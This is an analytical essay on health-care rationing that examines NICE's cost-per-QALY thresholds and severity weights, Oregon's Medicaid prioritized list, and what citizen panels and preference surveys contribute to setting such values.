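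The weights also rise in steps. Suppose existing care leaves the woman of 70 with a proportional shortfall of 0.94. At £25,000 per weighted QALY, a treatment that gains her two QALYs can cost up to £60,000 extra. If her shortfall is 0.95, it can cost up to £85,000 extra. The difference between the two shortfalls is 0.09 QALYs, or about five weeks of full health, and the uncertainty in a model of her future could easily be larger. Companies have a good reason to argue for a lower estimate of how well patients do on existing care, because it can be worth £25,000 a patient.

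This has mattered in practice, at least once. Wailoo and colleagues found one decision since 2022, on a pair of drugs for advanced lung cancer, that would probably have earned extra weight under NICE's previous rule and got none under the new one. Its proportional shortfall was only just below 0.85. (Members of the public who discussed the modifier for NICE also thought the cut-offs arbitrary, as The Social Agency's *NICE Listens* reports.)

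### Where the numbers came from

NICE had no explicit threshold when it began work in 1999. It formally adopted the range of £20,000 to £30,000 in 2004, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), which proposed giving ministers the power to set the threshold. The range reflected decisions its committees had already been making, and NICE considered it a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access.

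The severity weights have a similar history. From 2009, NICE gave a weight of about 1.7 to treatments that extended life by at least three months for patients with less than two years to live. A review later found little evidence that the public valued such treatments more than others, and better evidence that people wanted priority for severe illness in general. In 2022 NICE therefore replaced the end-of-life rule with the severity modifier, but intended the change to add nothing to the NHS's overall costs.

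Wailoo and colleagues, some of whom work for NICE, explain that analysts chose the new cut-offs and weights to keep the average weight per decision the same. In a sample of 464 past decisions, about 17.5% had met the end-of-life criteria, so the average weight under the old rule was roughly 1 + (0.175 × 0.7) = 1.12. Under the new table, 62.5% of those decisions would get a weight of 1, 29.3% would get 1.2 and 8.2% would get 1.7, which also averages 1.12.

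This method controls the total extra weight but doesn't determine who should get it. A single weight of 1.31 for every decision in the two severe groups would have produced the same average, as would many other combinations of weights and cut-offs. So 1.7 is not an estimate of how much more a QALY is worth to someone who is severely ill. The method also counts each decision equally, whether the treatment is for 200 patients or 20,000.

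Under the new modifier, 72% of the past decisions that met the end-of-life criteria would drop to a weight of 1.2 and 9% would get no extra weight, while about a quarter of the decisions that had not met the criteria would gain some. The drug industry's trade association complained that NICE was applying the modifier less often than expected. Wailoo and colleagues found an average weight of 1.125 across 91 decisions made under the new rules, so the complaint looks wrong so far, though the sample is not large. NICE also pointed out that 20 of 22 decisions that would probably have met the old criteria still ended in a recommendation.

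A change in how NICE measures health can shift these tradeoffs even if the weights stay the same. In August 2026 NICE adopted a new set of values for the questionnaire behind the QALY. With the new values, the general-population figure in Wailoo's example rises from 11.96 to 12.69 QALYs, so a 62-year-old could now, in principle, have an absolute shortfall of 12. NICE expects few treatments to change weight. But NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* describes a test on 39 past decisions in which cancer medicines became more cost-effective, and non-cancer medicines that improved quality of life without extending life became less so.

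### What the NHS gets for its money

NICE's manual states that the maximum price for a QALY should reflect the opportunity cost. It adds that NICE uses a range because it doesn't have complete enough information to work this out precisely.

In 2015 the health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues published a central estimate that the NHS gained one QALY for about every £13,000 of extra spending. They compared areas of England that spent more on a group of diseases with areas that spent less, and converted the difference in deaths into QALYs. The conversion relied on assumptions, because data on deaths are much better than data on quality of life. Charlton and DiStefano, who also draw on later studies, put the figure lower still, at about £5,000 to £10,000.

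If these estimates are roughly right, NICE's threshold is too high by NICE's own standard. The treatment that costs £60,000 and gains two QALYs would take about 4.6 QALYs from other patients at £13,000 each, or 12 at £5,000 each. Charlton and DiStefano also cite evidence that the losses fall disproportionately on people in deprived areas. Raising the range in 2026 moved it further from these estimates. Someone could still defend the higher range as a way to give patients access to new drugs or to support the drug industry, but those goals differ from getting the most health out of the budget.

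NICE's severity modifier gives extra weight to the health that severely ill patients gain from a new drug, but not to the health that severely ill patients lose when the NHS moves money away from their care. Charlton and DiStefano consider this the most serious problem with NICE's approach to fairness. They describe it for the older end-of-life rule, but it applies equally to the severity modifier.

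If the same treatment is given a weight of 1.7, the two QALYs gained count as 3.4. At £25,000 per QALY, the £60,000 it costs would have bought 2.4 QALYs elsewhere, so the treatment appears to do more good than harm by one weighted QALY. But if the patients who lose out are just as ill, their 2.4 QALYs should count as 4.1, and the treatment does more harm than good.

NICE requires analysts to show the net effect both with and without the weights. Here that would be a gain of 1.0 with them and a loss of 0.4 without them. NICE accepts that it may recommend treatments that reduce total health, citing "an ethical and moral rationale" for valuing some gains more. That is a reasonable defence of giving priority to the severely ill, but it doesn't explain why their losses should count for less than their gains. The obvious practical reason is that NICE doesn't know who will lose out.

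NICE could still use an average weight for the patients who lose out. If they were typically about as ill as those in NICE's past appraisals, their losses should be weighted by around 1.12. The loss would then be 2.7 weighted QALYs, and the treatment would still pass. The omission therefore matters much more if these patients are unusually ill, and whether they are is an empirical question.

### What committees add

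NICE considers more than where a treatment falls in its cost-effectiveness range. When a treatment costs more than £25,000 per QALY, the committee must also consider how certain the estimate is, whether there are benefits that QALYs miss, and how the treatment would affect health inequalities. Above £35,000, the case for the treatment must get stronger as the cost rises. Committees want more certainty about treatments that would take a larger share of the NHS budget. They can accept less certainty where good evidence is hard to collect, as with rare diseases, children, or complex new technologies. They can also recommend a drug only for some patients, or fund it for up to five years while the company collects better data.

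In ordinary appraisals, severity is the only one of these considerations with a fixed weight. If two treatments each cost £33,000 per QALY and had equally thin evidence, a committee could properly approve one for a rare childhood disease and reject one for high blood pressure. The manual gives no way to work out how high the price of the childhood treatment would have to go before the committee rejected it too. A programmer automating the committee's decisions would have to ask NICE for that number, which it has never set, or choose one without NICE's guidance.

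*Designing and Implementing Deliberative Processes for Health Technology Assessment* (Oortwijn, Husereau et al., 2022) argues that deliberation can reveal hidden assumptions and values, change participants' minds, and give people reason to see a process as fair even when they dislike the result. Deliberation also takes time and money, and a badly run discussion can favour the most powerful participants.

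NICE has replaced some committee judgements with formulas. According to *NICE's new methods*, committees used to exceed the usual threshold in individual cases, for example when a disease was very severe. After NICE was criticised for rejecting several life-extending cancer drugs in the late 2000s, it made such exceptions routine by using fixed multipliers. The multipliers made its handling of severity more predictable, but they also created the cut-offs described above.

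NICE uses a separate threshold of £100,000 per QALY for a few drugs for very rare and severe diseases. If each patient gains more than ten QALYs, NICE also applies a weight that rises in steps to 3 at 30 QALYs, so the NHS can end up paying £300,000 per QALY.

### Are NICE's policies coherent?

Charlton and DiStefano tested whether these rules fit together. They identified 7 values, 63 principles and 176 more specific standards in 20 NICE policy documents in force at the end of 2021, then tried to reconcile them so that they supported one another, or at least did not conflict. They argue that lasting conflicts between an institution's commitments should make people less confident that its decisions are justified. They don't claim that a coherent policy must be a good one, since an institution could be consistently wrong.

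Much of what NICE had written did fit together. Charlton and DiStefano found conflicts in four areas:

- Cost-effectiveness. NICE promised to fund treatments that produced more health than they displaced, but its threshold was well above the best estimates of what the NHS pays for a QALY.
- Priority groups. Several rules gave priority to overlapping groups, and no stated principle connected them. A young adult with a very rare disease could benefit from three at once, which brought the effective threshold to £300,000 per QALY or more. A slightly older adult who was just as ill with a commoner disease might benefit from none, and so face a threshold ten to fifteen times lower.
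- Uncertainty. NICE told committees not to recommend treatments without enough evidence, yet it also ran schemes to fund promising drugs whose evidence was weak.
- Innovation. NICE sometimes valued new technology for the health it would bring and sometimes for its contribution to the economy.

Some of this is out of date. The end-of-life rule, which treated a cancer patient expected to live 23 months far more favourably than one expected to live 25, no longer applies. But Charlton and DiStefano cite an analysis that found the 2022 reforms modest. The high threshold, the separate rules for very rare diseases and the sharp cut-offs remain.

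NICE argues that fairness sometimes requires putting a particular group's needs before those of the wider population. This justifies having exceptions, but each exception still needs its own reason. Charlton and DiStefano accept that committees might soften the cut-offs by applying the criteria flexibly, but they expect the results to stay fairly all-or-nothing.

A better answer, which they raise themselves, is that a public body in a democracy has to satisfy people who disagree, so its rules will look more like a negotiated settlement than a philosophical system. They reply that NICE should then say so, because it has committed to giving its reasons in public. This seems right, and the demand is fairly modest, since NICE could keep a special threshold for rare diseases as long as it explained why rarity matters. *Creating sustainable health care systems* (Littlejohns, Kieslich and colleagues,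 2019) had already offered a tool for auditing such institutions. Users grade how completely an institution's documents reflect values such as fairness, transparency and accountability, which come from the researchers' framework, not the institution's. Peter Littlejohns was NICE's founding clinical director, and his experience there convinced him that such bodies needed clearer ways to apply social values consistently.

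### Reproducing committee decisions with software

If committees apply consistent values, software with the right weights should be able to reproduce their decisions. Holmes tried this in *Can MCDA Informed AI Improve Consistency in HTA Decisions*, written for a conference in November 2026, using multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which scores each option on several criteria and combines the scores using explicit weights. Holmes set weights for clinical effectiveness, uncertainty, sustainability, equity and health need, combined them with cost-effectiveness figures from NICE's published papers, and compared the software's recommendations with NICE's decisions.

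The tool's recommendations generally matched the committees'. Where they differed, Holmes couldn't tell why from the public reports. Changing the weights made little difference to the match. Holmes concludes that committees rely on human judgement in each case and don't give the additional factors a consistent value.

That may be true, but most of the result has a simpler explanation. If cost-effectiveness settles most decisions, almost any weights on the other factors will reproduce those decisions. The agreement is then weak evidence that Holmes found the committees' values. Similarly, the kidney-exchange software of Freedman and colleagues gave nearly the same matches with two very different sets of scores. The agreement is also hard to judge because Holmes reports neither the number of appraisals nor the rate of agreement. A program that always recommended the drug would have matched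 20 of the 22 decisions that NICE singled out in its defence of the severity modifier.

Cases where a committee's decision differs from the formula's result are more informative than cases where the two agree, because something other than the formula probably decided them. The committee may have noticed a benefit that the criteria left out, or it may have treated two similar drugs differently for no good reason. A designer would want an automated allocator to copy the first kind of decision and not the second, but the published reports weren't clear enough for Holmes to tell them apart.

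## What happened when Oregon computed a ranking from public values?

In 1990 an Oregon commission ranked medical treatments with a formula that used the public's opinions about health. The commissioners rejected the result and built a second list from ranked categories and their own judgement. The federal government refused that list in 1992, partly because it thought the public's opinions were biased against disabled people. It approved a revised list in 1993.

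### More people, fewer services

In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy in Oregon, needed a bone marrow transplant for leukaemia. The state legislature had stopped paying for transplants through Medicaid earlier that year, and he died. According to *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997), the case influenced John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate. A state can cut Medicaid spending by covering fewer people, paying doctors less or covering fewer treatments. Kitzhaber preferred to cover fewer treatments and hoped that a ranked list would limit the cuts to the least effective ones.

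Kitzhaber's 1989 law opened Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line, when the programme accepted only 57% of them. A commission of 11 people, five of them doctors, would rank treatments "from the most important to the least important", wording that Kitzhaber quotes in his own account, *The Oregon Health Plan*. Legislators would then decide how far down the list Medicaid would pay, but they could not change the order.

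The commission held 12 public hearings and about 50 community meetings, and surveyed 1,001 people by telephone, as its staff members DiPrete and Coffman report in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*. The meetings were closer to consultation than to deliberation about particular tradeoffs. Two-thirds of those who came worked in health care, and only 5% were on Medicaid.

### What the telephone survey measured

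The formula's values came from the telephone survey. People rated 23 symptoms and several limits on daily life from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). If someone rated the best possible health 90 and trouble talking 72, the loss from trouble talking was (90 − 72) ÷ 100 = 0.18 of full health. The commission averaged these losses across everyone who answered.

Some of the averages were very odd. Losing consciousness from seizures or coma took away 0.114, while stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea took away 0.370. Needing a walker or wheelchair took away 0.373, compared with 0.060 in an earlier Californian survey. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, part of a 1992 evaluation for Congress, attributes these results to the interview method. Interviewers described several problems together, then removed them one at a time, and analysts used the difference between answers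 as the weight of the problem removed. Losing consciousness therefore counted only for the harm it added to being in a nursing home, confined to bed and unable to eat without help. Needing a walker or wheelchair was the last problem left, so analysts compared it with perfect health.

The questions also confused people. Thirty-eight percent gave at least one logically inconsistent answer, such as rating an earache above the best possible health. The commission kept these answers so that the sample would still represent the state.

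### Tooth caps and appendectomies

The other inputs were costs and outcomes. Hundreds of specialists estimated how patients would do with and without each treatment, because good studies were rare. The formula divided the cost of a treatment by the health it would bring:

Cost per well-year = cost ÷ (gain in well-being × years the gain lasts)

A well-year is essentially a QALY. The standard argument for this calculation, which Hadorn discusses in *Oregon priority setting process*, is that funding the treatments with the lowest ratios first gets the most health out of any budget.

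The commissioners thought the list was absurd. CancerNetwork reported that the commission's chair called it "disastrous" and complained that the computer had made diaper rash a top concern. In the best-known example, capping a tooth ranked slightly above removing an inflamed appendix. Hadorn, a physician, published the figures in a 1991 journal article. A cap cost $38.10 and improved well-being by 0.08 for four years, which is 0.32 well-years at about $119 each. An appendectomy cost $5,744 and improved well-being by 0.97 for 48 years, which is 46.6 well-years at about $123 each.

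Bad data could explain this pair. If the cap improved well-being by only 0.04, a well-year would cost $238 and the cap would fall far below the appendectomy. But better data would not prevent similar results elsewhere, because the formula lets a low price make up for a small benefit. For the price of one appendectomy, Medicaid could cap about 150 teeth and gain 48 well-years. Anyone who thinks 150 capped teeth matter less than one life has to reject the objective, even if the figures are accurate. This is the aggregation problem that Daniels thought philosophers had not solved.

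Oregon's law required a ranking by importance, but the formula ranked treatments by value for money. This mismatch explains the problem better than DiPrete and Coffman's conclusion that a cost-utility formula can't measure how important it is to treat a condition. Their conclusion is only partly right, because the survey weights did measure, though poorly, how bad each condition was. NICE uses a similar ratio but avoids this problem because it compares each treatment with a threshold. Both the cap and the appendectomy would pass easily, so nobody would need to rank them.

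Hadorn argued in 1991 that the main problem was the objective. People feel a duty to rescue an identifiable person whose life is in danger when an effective treatment exists, and he thought any plan that ignored this duty would fail. He was right about Oregon. It is less clear that the duty justifies a different ranking, because a list drawn up in advance concerns patients whom nobody can yet identify. A defender of his view could reply that every patient with appendicitis becomes identifiable on reaching the hospital, and that a doctor would then have to turn that person away.

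### Ranked categories and moves by hand

The commission abandoned the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories, which it ranked mainly by what the public had said it valued. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care. Infertility services came fifteenth, and treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. Effectiveness and cost affected the order only within a category. The commissioners then moved individual treatments by hand where the order still looked wrong to them.

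The 1991 list paired 709 conditions with treatments. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that it began with bacterial pneumonia and ended with babies born with little or no brain. The legislature funded the first 587 pairs. The survey weights had taken a lot of work, but they hardly affected the final order.

### The disability ruling

Oregon needed a waiver from federal Medicaid rules before it could use the list. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused in August 1992, saying that the Americans with Disabilities Act had taken effect the month before. HHS (1992) argued that the list rested substantially on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a nondisabled person's.

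HHS's main evidence was the telephone survey. People without a disability tend to rate life with it as worse than disabled people do, and the commission's own report had found this pattern. Oregon replied that the survey had only a limited effect. But when its analysts replaced every survey value with 0.5, more than 120 treatments moved at least 30 places and one moved 161. HHS also objected that commissioners had moved some treatments by hand to reflect "quality of life" and "ability to function", criteria that favour people whom treatment can restore to full health. It found no medical reason for ranking liver transplants at line 690 for alcoholic cirrhosis and at line 366 for other cirrhosis.

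A better survey would have answered only part of this objection. Suppose a treatment gives someone ten more years of life, all of them in a wheelchair. Those years equal 6.3 well-years under Oregon's weight and 9.4 under California's. Surveying wheelchair users might bring the figure closer to ten, but any deduction makes saving this person count for less than saving someone who can walk. Disability groups later made similar complaints about pandemic triage protocols.

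The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, was more favourable. It had found the same bias in the survey, but Office of Technology Assessment's *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992) concluded that the list as a whole, with the line at 587, was "not irrational or discriminatory". The two findings are compatible, because a biased input can reorder a list without pushing anything across the line. When the Office corrected the survey for inconsistent answers, which is a different flaw, 49 treatments moved ten or more places and none crossed it. HHS had a good reason to worry anyway, since the legislature could move the line later. (Some Oregonians suspected that President Bush simply didn't want to be known for rationing in an election year.)

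After the ruling against biased public opinion, the commission dropped the survey and ranked each treatment again by how much it changed the chance of death or disability. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993 but still had concerns about the Act and asked for more changes, according to NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?*. DiPrete and Coffman recall that federal lawyers would accept only two factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The 11 commissioners therefore relied more on their own judgement, and used it to bring back values that the public had expressed. Bodenheimer reports that about 85% of the treatments ended up almost where they had been before.

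### The list in use

The plan began in February 1994 and added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid within three years. It refused less care than its critics had feared. Treatments below the line accounted for only about 10% of spending, and Medicaid always paid for the visits and tests needed for a diagnosis. Most patients belonged to health plans that received a fixed payment per member, and these plans could approve treatments below the line at their own expense. One paid $75,000 for an unproven treatment for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour. Some doctors also recorded a diagnosis above the line for a patient whose real condition was below it.

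Federal officials limited how far the state could move the line, so the list never worked as Kitzhaber had intended. When money ran short, the state had to restrict eligibility and payments to providers instead, as DiPrete and Coffman acknowledge. Kitzhaber had wanted to avoid both kinds of cut.

In 2006 the commission went back to a formula, this time with weights it had chosen itself. It put each treatment into one of nine categories and multiplied the category's weight by scores for the condition's impact, the treatment's effectiveness and how often patients need it. The commission used cost only to break ties. Prevention had a weight of 95, comfort care 65 and treatment of fatal conditions 40. If a preventive service and a treatment for a fatal condition each scored 12 for impact, 4 for effectiveness and 1 for need, the preventive service would get 4,560 points and the treatment 1,920.

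This nearly reversed the priorities of 1991, when treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first. The commission received little public input. The Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* (2006) records that a survey sent to more than 200 doctors, hospitals and clinics drew 31 replies. Despite the new order, DiPrete and Coffman expected almost no change in which treatments Medicaid would refuse. A treatment's exact place matters only if it is near the funding line, so the commission could reorder the top of the list without affecting any patient.

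### The end of the list

In March 2022 the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, reminded Medicaid officials of the 1992 refusal as they considered whether to renew Oregon's waiver (NCD (2022)). Later that year Oregon and the federal Medicaid agency agreed to remove the list from the waiver. The state first said it would keep the list under other rules, then announced it would phase the list out, according to COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025). The disability objection may have contributed, but The Lund Report, a regional health news site, found the reason for the decision unclear.

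Oregon is due to stop using the list to decide coverage on 1 January 2027. In April 2026 the list had 641 lines, of which Medicaid paid for 470. A bill to remove the list from state law failed in 2026, but the federal agency had already confirmed that Oregon could no longer refuse care because of a treatment's rank. Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026) set 1 October as the deadline for submitting the necessary changes, with federal approval expected before the new year. The state will then cover all medically necessary treatments in the categories it funds, including some for fibromyalgia and tension headaches that now rank too low to be covered. It will keep a revised list as guidance on what is medically necessary.

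The state expects the additional treatments to raise its payments to health plans by 0.7%, so by the end the line was saving very little money. The line had not moved since 2012, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project*.

### Revision or abandonment?

Oregon's commissioners changed their rule when they could not accept its recommendations. Philosophers call this back-and-forth between principles and judgements about cases "reflective equilibrium", and many think it is the best method available. But it can also be an excuse for ignoring what the public said. One test is whether the commissioners could give a general reason for each change and apply it to cases that nobody had complained about.

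The ranked categories pass this test. Putting life-saving treatment ahead of minor complaints is a general reason, and the commission applied it to all 709 pairs, not just to teeth and appendixes. The changes commissioners made by hand mostly fail, because DiPrete and Coffman explain them only as the commissioners' best judgement. The commission kept the public's broad values and was justified in dropping the survey, whose weights were poor and probably biased, but it never replaced those weights with better measurements of what the public valued.

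Under a new method, 85% of the list barely moved. This could be because most treatments have a fairly obvious place, or because the commissioners had been deciding the order by judgement all along. An outsider can't tell which without a recorded reason for each move.

Designers of an automated allocator could use the same approach with better records. Before anyone relies on the system, they could run it on past cases, collect objections to the results, and check whether correcting the data would resolve each one. If it wouldn't, they would need to change the objective or explain why the result is right despite looking wrong. They should give a reason for any change to the rule and rerun all the cases, so that reviewers can see which other results change.

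Reviewing a ranking is harder with an automated allocator than it was in Oregon, where commissioners could read every line. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the list's main weakness was that a single line mixed patients with very good and very poor prospects. It also thought that separating them might make the list too complicated to produce. Software can score each patient separately, but then nobody can read every ranking it might produce, so reviewers have to choose which cases to check.

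Reviewers can also share the prejudices built into a rule. Oregon's commissioners reviewed the list by hand and still left the two kinds of cirrhosis 324 lines apart. The objection came from lawyers for another government.

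## What do citizen panels contribute, and what do they leave unsettled?

Oregon's commission consulted thousands of people but gave few of them time to learn about a tradeoff and argue over it. A citizen panel gives that time to a small, diverse group of the public, who hear evidence, discuss it and report their judgement. NICE has used such panels since 2002, and they have given it principles and reasons but hardly any numbers.

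### The Citizens Council

NICE began with a standing panel of 30 people called the Citizens Council. In his foreword to Watts's *Inequalities in Health* (2006), the report of one of the council's meetings, NICE's chairman Michael Rawlins explained that NICE wanted the council because NICE's advisers were qualified to judge science but had "no special legitimacy to impose their own social values". According to Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, a specialist company advertised for members and chose them by random selection and telephone interviews, aiming for a cross-section of ages, backgrounds and regions. Members served for three years and met twice a year to question experts and answer a question that NICE had set.

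The NICE Citizens Council (2003) agreed unanimously that a patient's age should count in some circumstances, but thought NICE should not be more generous to a treatment because of age alone. In *Departing from the threshold* (2008), the council voted on what would justify paying more than usual. Saving a life came first with 24 votes, which fits Hadorn's view that people feel a duty to rescue. But preventing greater harm later got 23 votes, as did illness resulting from NHS negligence, and treating children got 22. When large majorities approve of several reasons for an exception, a committee still doesn't know which should take priority or how much extra to pay.

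Health inequalities divided the members more. In the final vote, in June 2006, 15 wanted NICE to concentrate on the most disadvantaged even if this did little for the population as a whole. Ten preferred to improve everyone's health even if the gap widened, and one couldn't choose. On the first morning, members had shared out imaginary funds among seven health programmes, and only five members said that reducing inequality had guided their choices. Watts took the final vote as a sign that most members sympathised with giving priority to the disadvantaged. The company that ran a later panel for NICE on the same subject called the result a stalemate.

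Members of the NICE Citizens Council began a 2008 meeting confused about how to account for the severity of illness and ended it in near agreement. At the start, 20 of the 26 present said that NICE should take severity into account, but after an explanation of the options only 11 would say how. Five wanted to build it into the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), and six wanted committees to consider it alongside the other evidence. By the end, members voted 24 to 2 for taking severity into account, and all 24 opposed building it into the QALY. *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008) reports their reasons, which were that the QALY already reflected severity to some extent and that adding weights would make it harder to understand and leave committees less flexible. The members had also seen a weakness in the quality scores when one of them, a cheerful wheelchair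 user, filled in the questionnaire and got a score below zero, which rated her life as worse than death.

The Council could only advise. NICE invited public comments on each report, and its Board then decided what to put into *Social Value Judgements*, a guideline for NICE's committees. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* lists the Council's recommendations as one of many influences on these values, along with government policy, research and the experience of Board members.

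When NICE introduced its severity modifier in 2022, it did what the Council had advised against. NICE could reply that the Council also wanted everyone to be able to follow a committee's reasoning, and that a published table is easier to follow than a committee's discretion. The Council had asked for both flexibility and transparency without saying how much of one to give up for the other. Designers of an automated allocator have to make that choice, because software can't take severity "into consideration" without a rule for how much it counts.

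### Ten hours on severe illness

The Council operated until 2015 (Baker, Mason and colleagues, 2021, *Public values and plurality in health priority setting*). In 2021 NICE started NICE Listens, a programme in which outside companies recruit a new group for each topic. NICE reports that it has held four dialogues: on health inequalities (28 people), environmental sustainability (23), priorities for NICE's guidance (56), and severe illness.

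The Social Agency ran the dialogue on severe illness between July and September 2025. It recruited 30 people and offered each up to £375. Twenty-three completed all four workshops, which lasted ten hours in total. At the first, moderators used Lego bricks to show that money for a new treatment comes out of other care. Four experts with differing views on the severity modifier spoke at the second. At the third, participants acted as a NICE committee. At the fourth, they debated draft statements of what the public wanted.

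Hardly any participants had known that the NHS gets no extra money when NICE approves a drug. Most accepted from the start that severe illness deserves some priority. Learning about opportunity cost did not reverse this view, but it made many of them more cautious, and they came to think that NICE should use the modifier rarely, and for treatments that work very well. Some wanted the most health for the money, while others thought it unfair for people to lose care because their illness was less severe. Many were frustrated that NICE doesn't know who will lose out, and some doubted that it could make an ethical decision without knowing.

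They did not apply the lesson consistently, because some also wanted NICE to raise its ordinary threshold, which would take more money from other care. The Social Agency points out the contradiction but adds that the threshold was outside the dialogue's scope, so nobody had discussed it in depth.

In the mock committee, 24 participants gave priority scores to four hypothetical treatments.

| Condition | NICE's severity weight | Average priority score | Common reasons |
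|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal muscular atrophy | 1.7 | 8.0 | Affects very young children |
| Sickle cell disease | 1.2 | 7.6 | Severe pain; the treatment is close to a cure |
| Asthma | 1 | 7.0 | Affects millions of people |
| Late-stage pancreatic cancer | 1.2 | 4.9 | Two extra months, mostly for people over 70 |

Participants put asthma well above pancreatic cancer, but that doesn't mean they rejected NICE's weights. A priority score covers everything about a treatment, while the modifier applies to each QALY. The two extra months from the pancreatic cancer treatment are at most 0.17 QALYs, and multiplying by 1.2 gives only 0.2, so someone who fully accepted NICE's weight for pancreatic cancer could still have given the treatment a low score. The scores show which considerations mattered to people, but they can't be converted into weights.

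At the last workshop, participants strongly supported extra weight for treatments that stop an illness from becoming severe. Most also wanted NICE to consider the effects on carers and on the NHS's workload. They reached no consensus on age. Many wanted everyone to have a fair chance of a long life but were uncomfortable when this meant older people lost out. A few called any use of age discriminatory. Participants agreed that the number of people affected mattered but disagreed about how. Some would favour common conditions because more people would benefit, while others feared that rare ones would be neglected. Most opposed extra weight for conditions that affect disadvantaged groups.

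The participants could not see how NICE had arrived at its cut-offs or its weights of 1.2 and 1.7, and some suggested a sliding scale instead. Analysts had chosen the exact figures to keep the average weight unchanged, so there was no moral argument behind them. Participants could say that the figures should be higher or lower but struggled to suggest better ones. The Social Agency says in its account of the method that a dialogue like this is unsuitable for finding specific values.

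### Disadvantage in 2021 and 2025

The opposition to extra weight for disadvantaged groups looks surprising given the results of the 2021 dialogue. Basis Social, which ran the dialogue, deliberately recruited more people from ethnic minorities and deprived areas. The 28 participants met for four two-hour online workshops and agreed that NICE should help reduce health inequalities. When asked to choose between two unnamed groups, most would accept a smaller rise in average life expectancy to help the group with worse health.

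That agreement weakened once the groups were named. Participants disliked giving priority for ethnicity or gender alone and preferred to look at income and where people lived. Very few were consistent across the scenarios. Basis Social found that they moved between four considerations: what felt morally right, whether people could control what had made them ill, how much the participant identified with those people, and how much health the money would bring. For instance, some said that homeless people had made bad choices, and others answered that many were homeless because of mental illness. Most participants were fairly firm, though, in refusing to shorten the lives of the better-off to close the gap.

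The 2025 question was also narrower, because it concerned one multiplier for new treatments. Several participants thought social inequality was the government's job, and many feared a public backlash if NICE seemed to favour particular groups. The Social Agency thinks anti-immigration protests that year may have added to this fear, and doesn't know whether a panel in a calmer year would have answered differently. Predicting that other people will react badly is different from judging the extra weight unfair, and an institution that recorded only "mostly opposed" would lose that distinction.

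A few participants, mostly younger people from ethnic minorities, supported the extra weight very strongly and thought the others didn't understand how some conditions affect minorities. But the disagreement was not simply between ethnic groups. Twelve of the 23 people who finished were from ethnic minorities, so the majority against the extra weight must have included some of them.

### A survey that produced weights

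In a stated-preference survey, researchers infer values from the choices people say they would make between described options. Hayes, Radu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, surveyed 997 people for the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, and used the 990 complete responses. The drug industry's trade association, whose members would benefit from more generous weights, paid for the study.

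The researchers used the person trade-off method. Respondents imagined two groups of 100 patients, with enough resources to treat only one. One group would lose 20% of its future health to illness, and the other would lose more, say 75%. If a respondent chose the sicker group, the researchers enlarged the other group until the respondent had no preference between them. A respondent who reached that point at 150 patients valued a sicker patient's gain 1.5 times as much as a less sick patient's. The researchers repeated this for six levels of severity.

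| Share of future health lost | Median weight | Mean weight | NICE's weight for this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 2.22 | 1 |
| 65% | 1.75 | 2.44 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 2.56 | 1 |
| 85% | 1.75 | 2.53 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 1.61 | 2.55 | 1.7 |

When asked directly, respondents said on average that illness becomes severe at a loss of 48% of future health and very severe at 64%. NICE's cut-offs are 85% and 95%. Hayes and colleagues conclude that NICE sets its threshold for priority too high and gives too little priority at almost every level of severity.

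The survey's weights also differ from NICE's in shape. NICE's weight rises from 1 to 1.7 between a loss of 75% and a loss of 95%, while the survey's median stays level and then falls. Respondents gave moderately severe illness priority over mild illness, but they mostly did not favour very severe illness over moderately severe. Both of NICE's thresholds fall between moderately severe and very severe illness, so simply raising its weights would not make them match the survey's.

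The numbers depend heavily on the researchers' decisions. At a loss of 65%, a treatment that costs £30,000 per QALY would cost about £17,100 per weighted QALY using the median and £12,300 using the mean. Hayes and colleagues prefer the median because a few respondents gave extreme answers, such as choosing to treat 100 sicker patients rather than 1,000 others. That is reasonable, but it also reduces the influence of how strongly those respondents held their views.

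The order of the questions mattered too. In pilot interviews that began with mild illness, many people reached the maximum weight at only moderate severity, so the researchers began the final survey with the most severe case. This probably lowered the weights, which is some evidence that they didn't design the survey to please its funder. It also means an equally defensible survey could have produced higher weights.

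A large sample was no guarantee of a representative or consistent one. Sixty-one percent of respondents had been through higher education, compared with 34% in the census. Sixty percent agreed that the NHS should be willing to spend more on severely ill patients, and 65% agreed that a health system should produce as much health as possible regardless of who receives it. At least a quarter must therefore have agreed with both, although the two often conflict. In a later journal article with the same title, Hayes and colleagues were more cautious and called for further research, especially on patients of other ages. (The survey described patients of 40 or 45.)

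### Why the panel and the survey disagreed

Survey respondents put the cut-offs far below NICE's, while the 2025 panel could not agree on whether to lower them. The hours the panel spent learning about opportunity cost can't fully explain this difference. Survey respondents also had to choose between two groups, and 61% agreed that spending more on severe illness leaves less for other patients.

The two groups also answered different questions. To isolate severity, Hayes and colleagues told respondents the patients' age, gave every patient the same gain from treatment and left out everything else. The panel discussed a policy with all its side effects. Some participants opposed higher weights because they expected drug companies to raise their prices in response. Someone could hold that view and still think a severely ill patient's QALY is worth 1.75 times as much as another patient's.

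Baker and colleagues compare surveys with citizen panels. A survey counts everyone's preferences equally and gives a definite answer, but it leaves out people's reasons, and its averages hide disagreement. A panel tests those reasons and looks for proposals that people with different views can live with, but it has to be small for everyone to be heard, and researchers often explain poorly how the group reached its conclusion.

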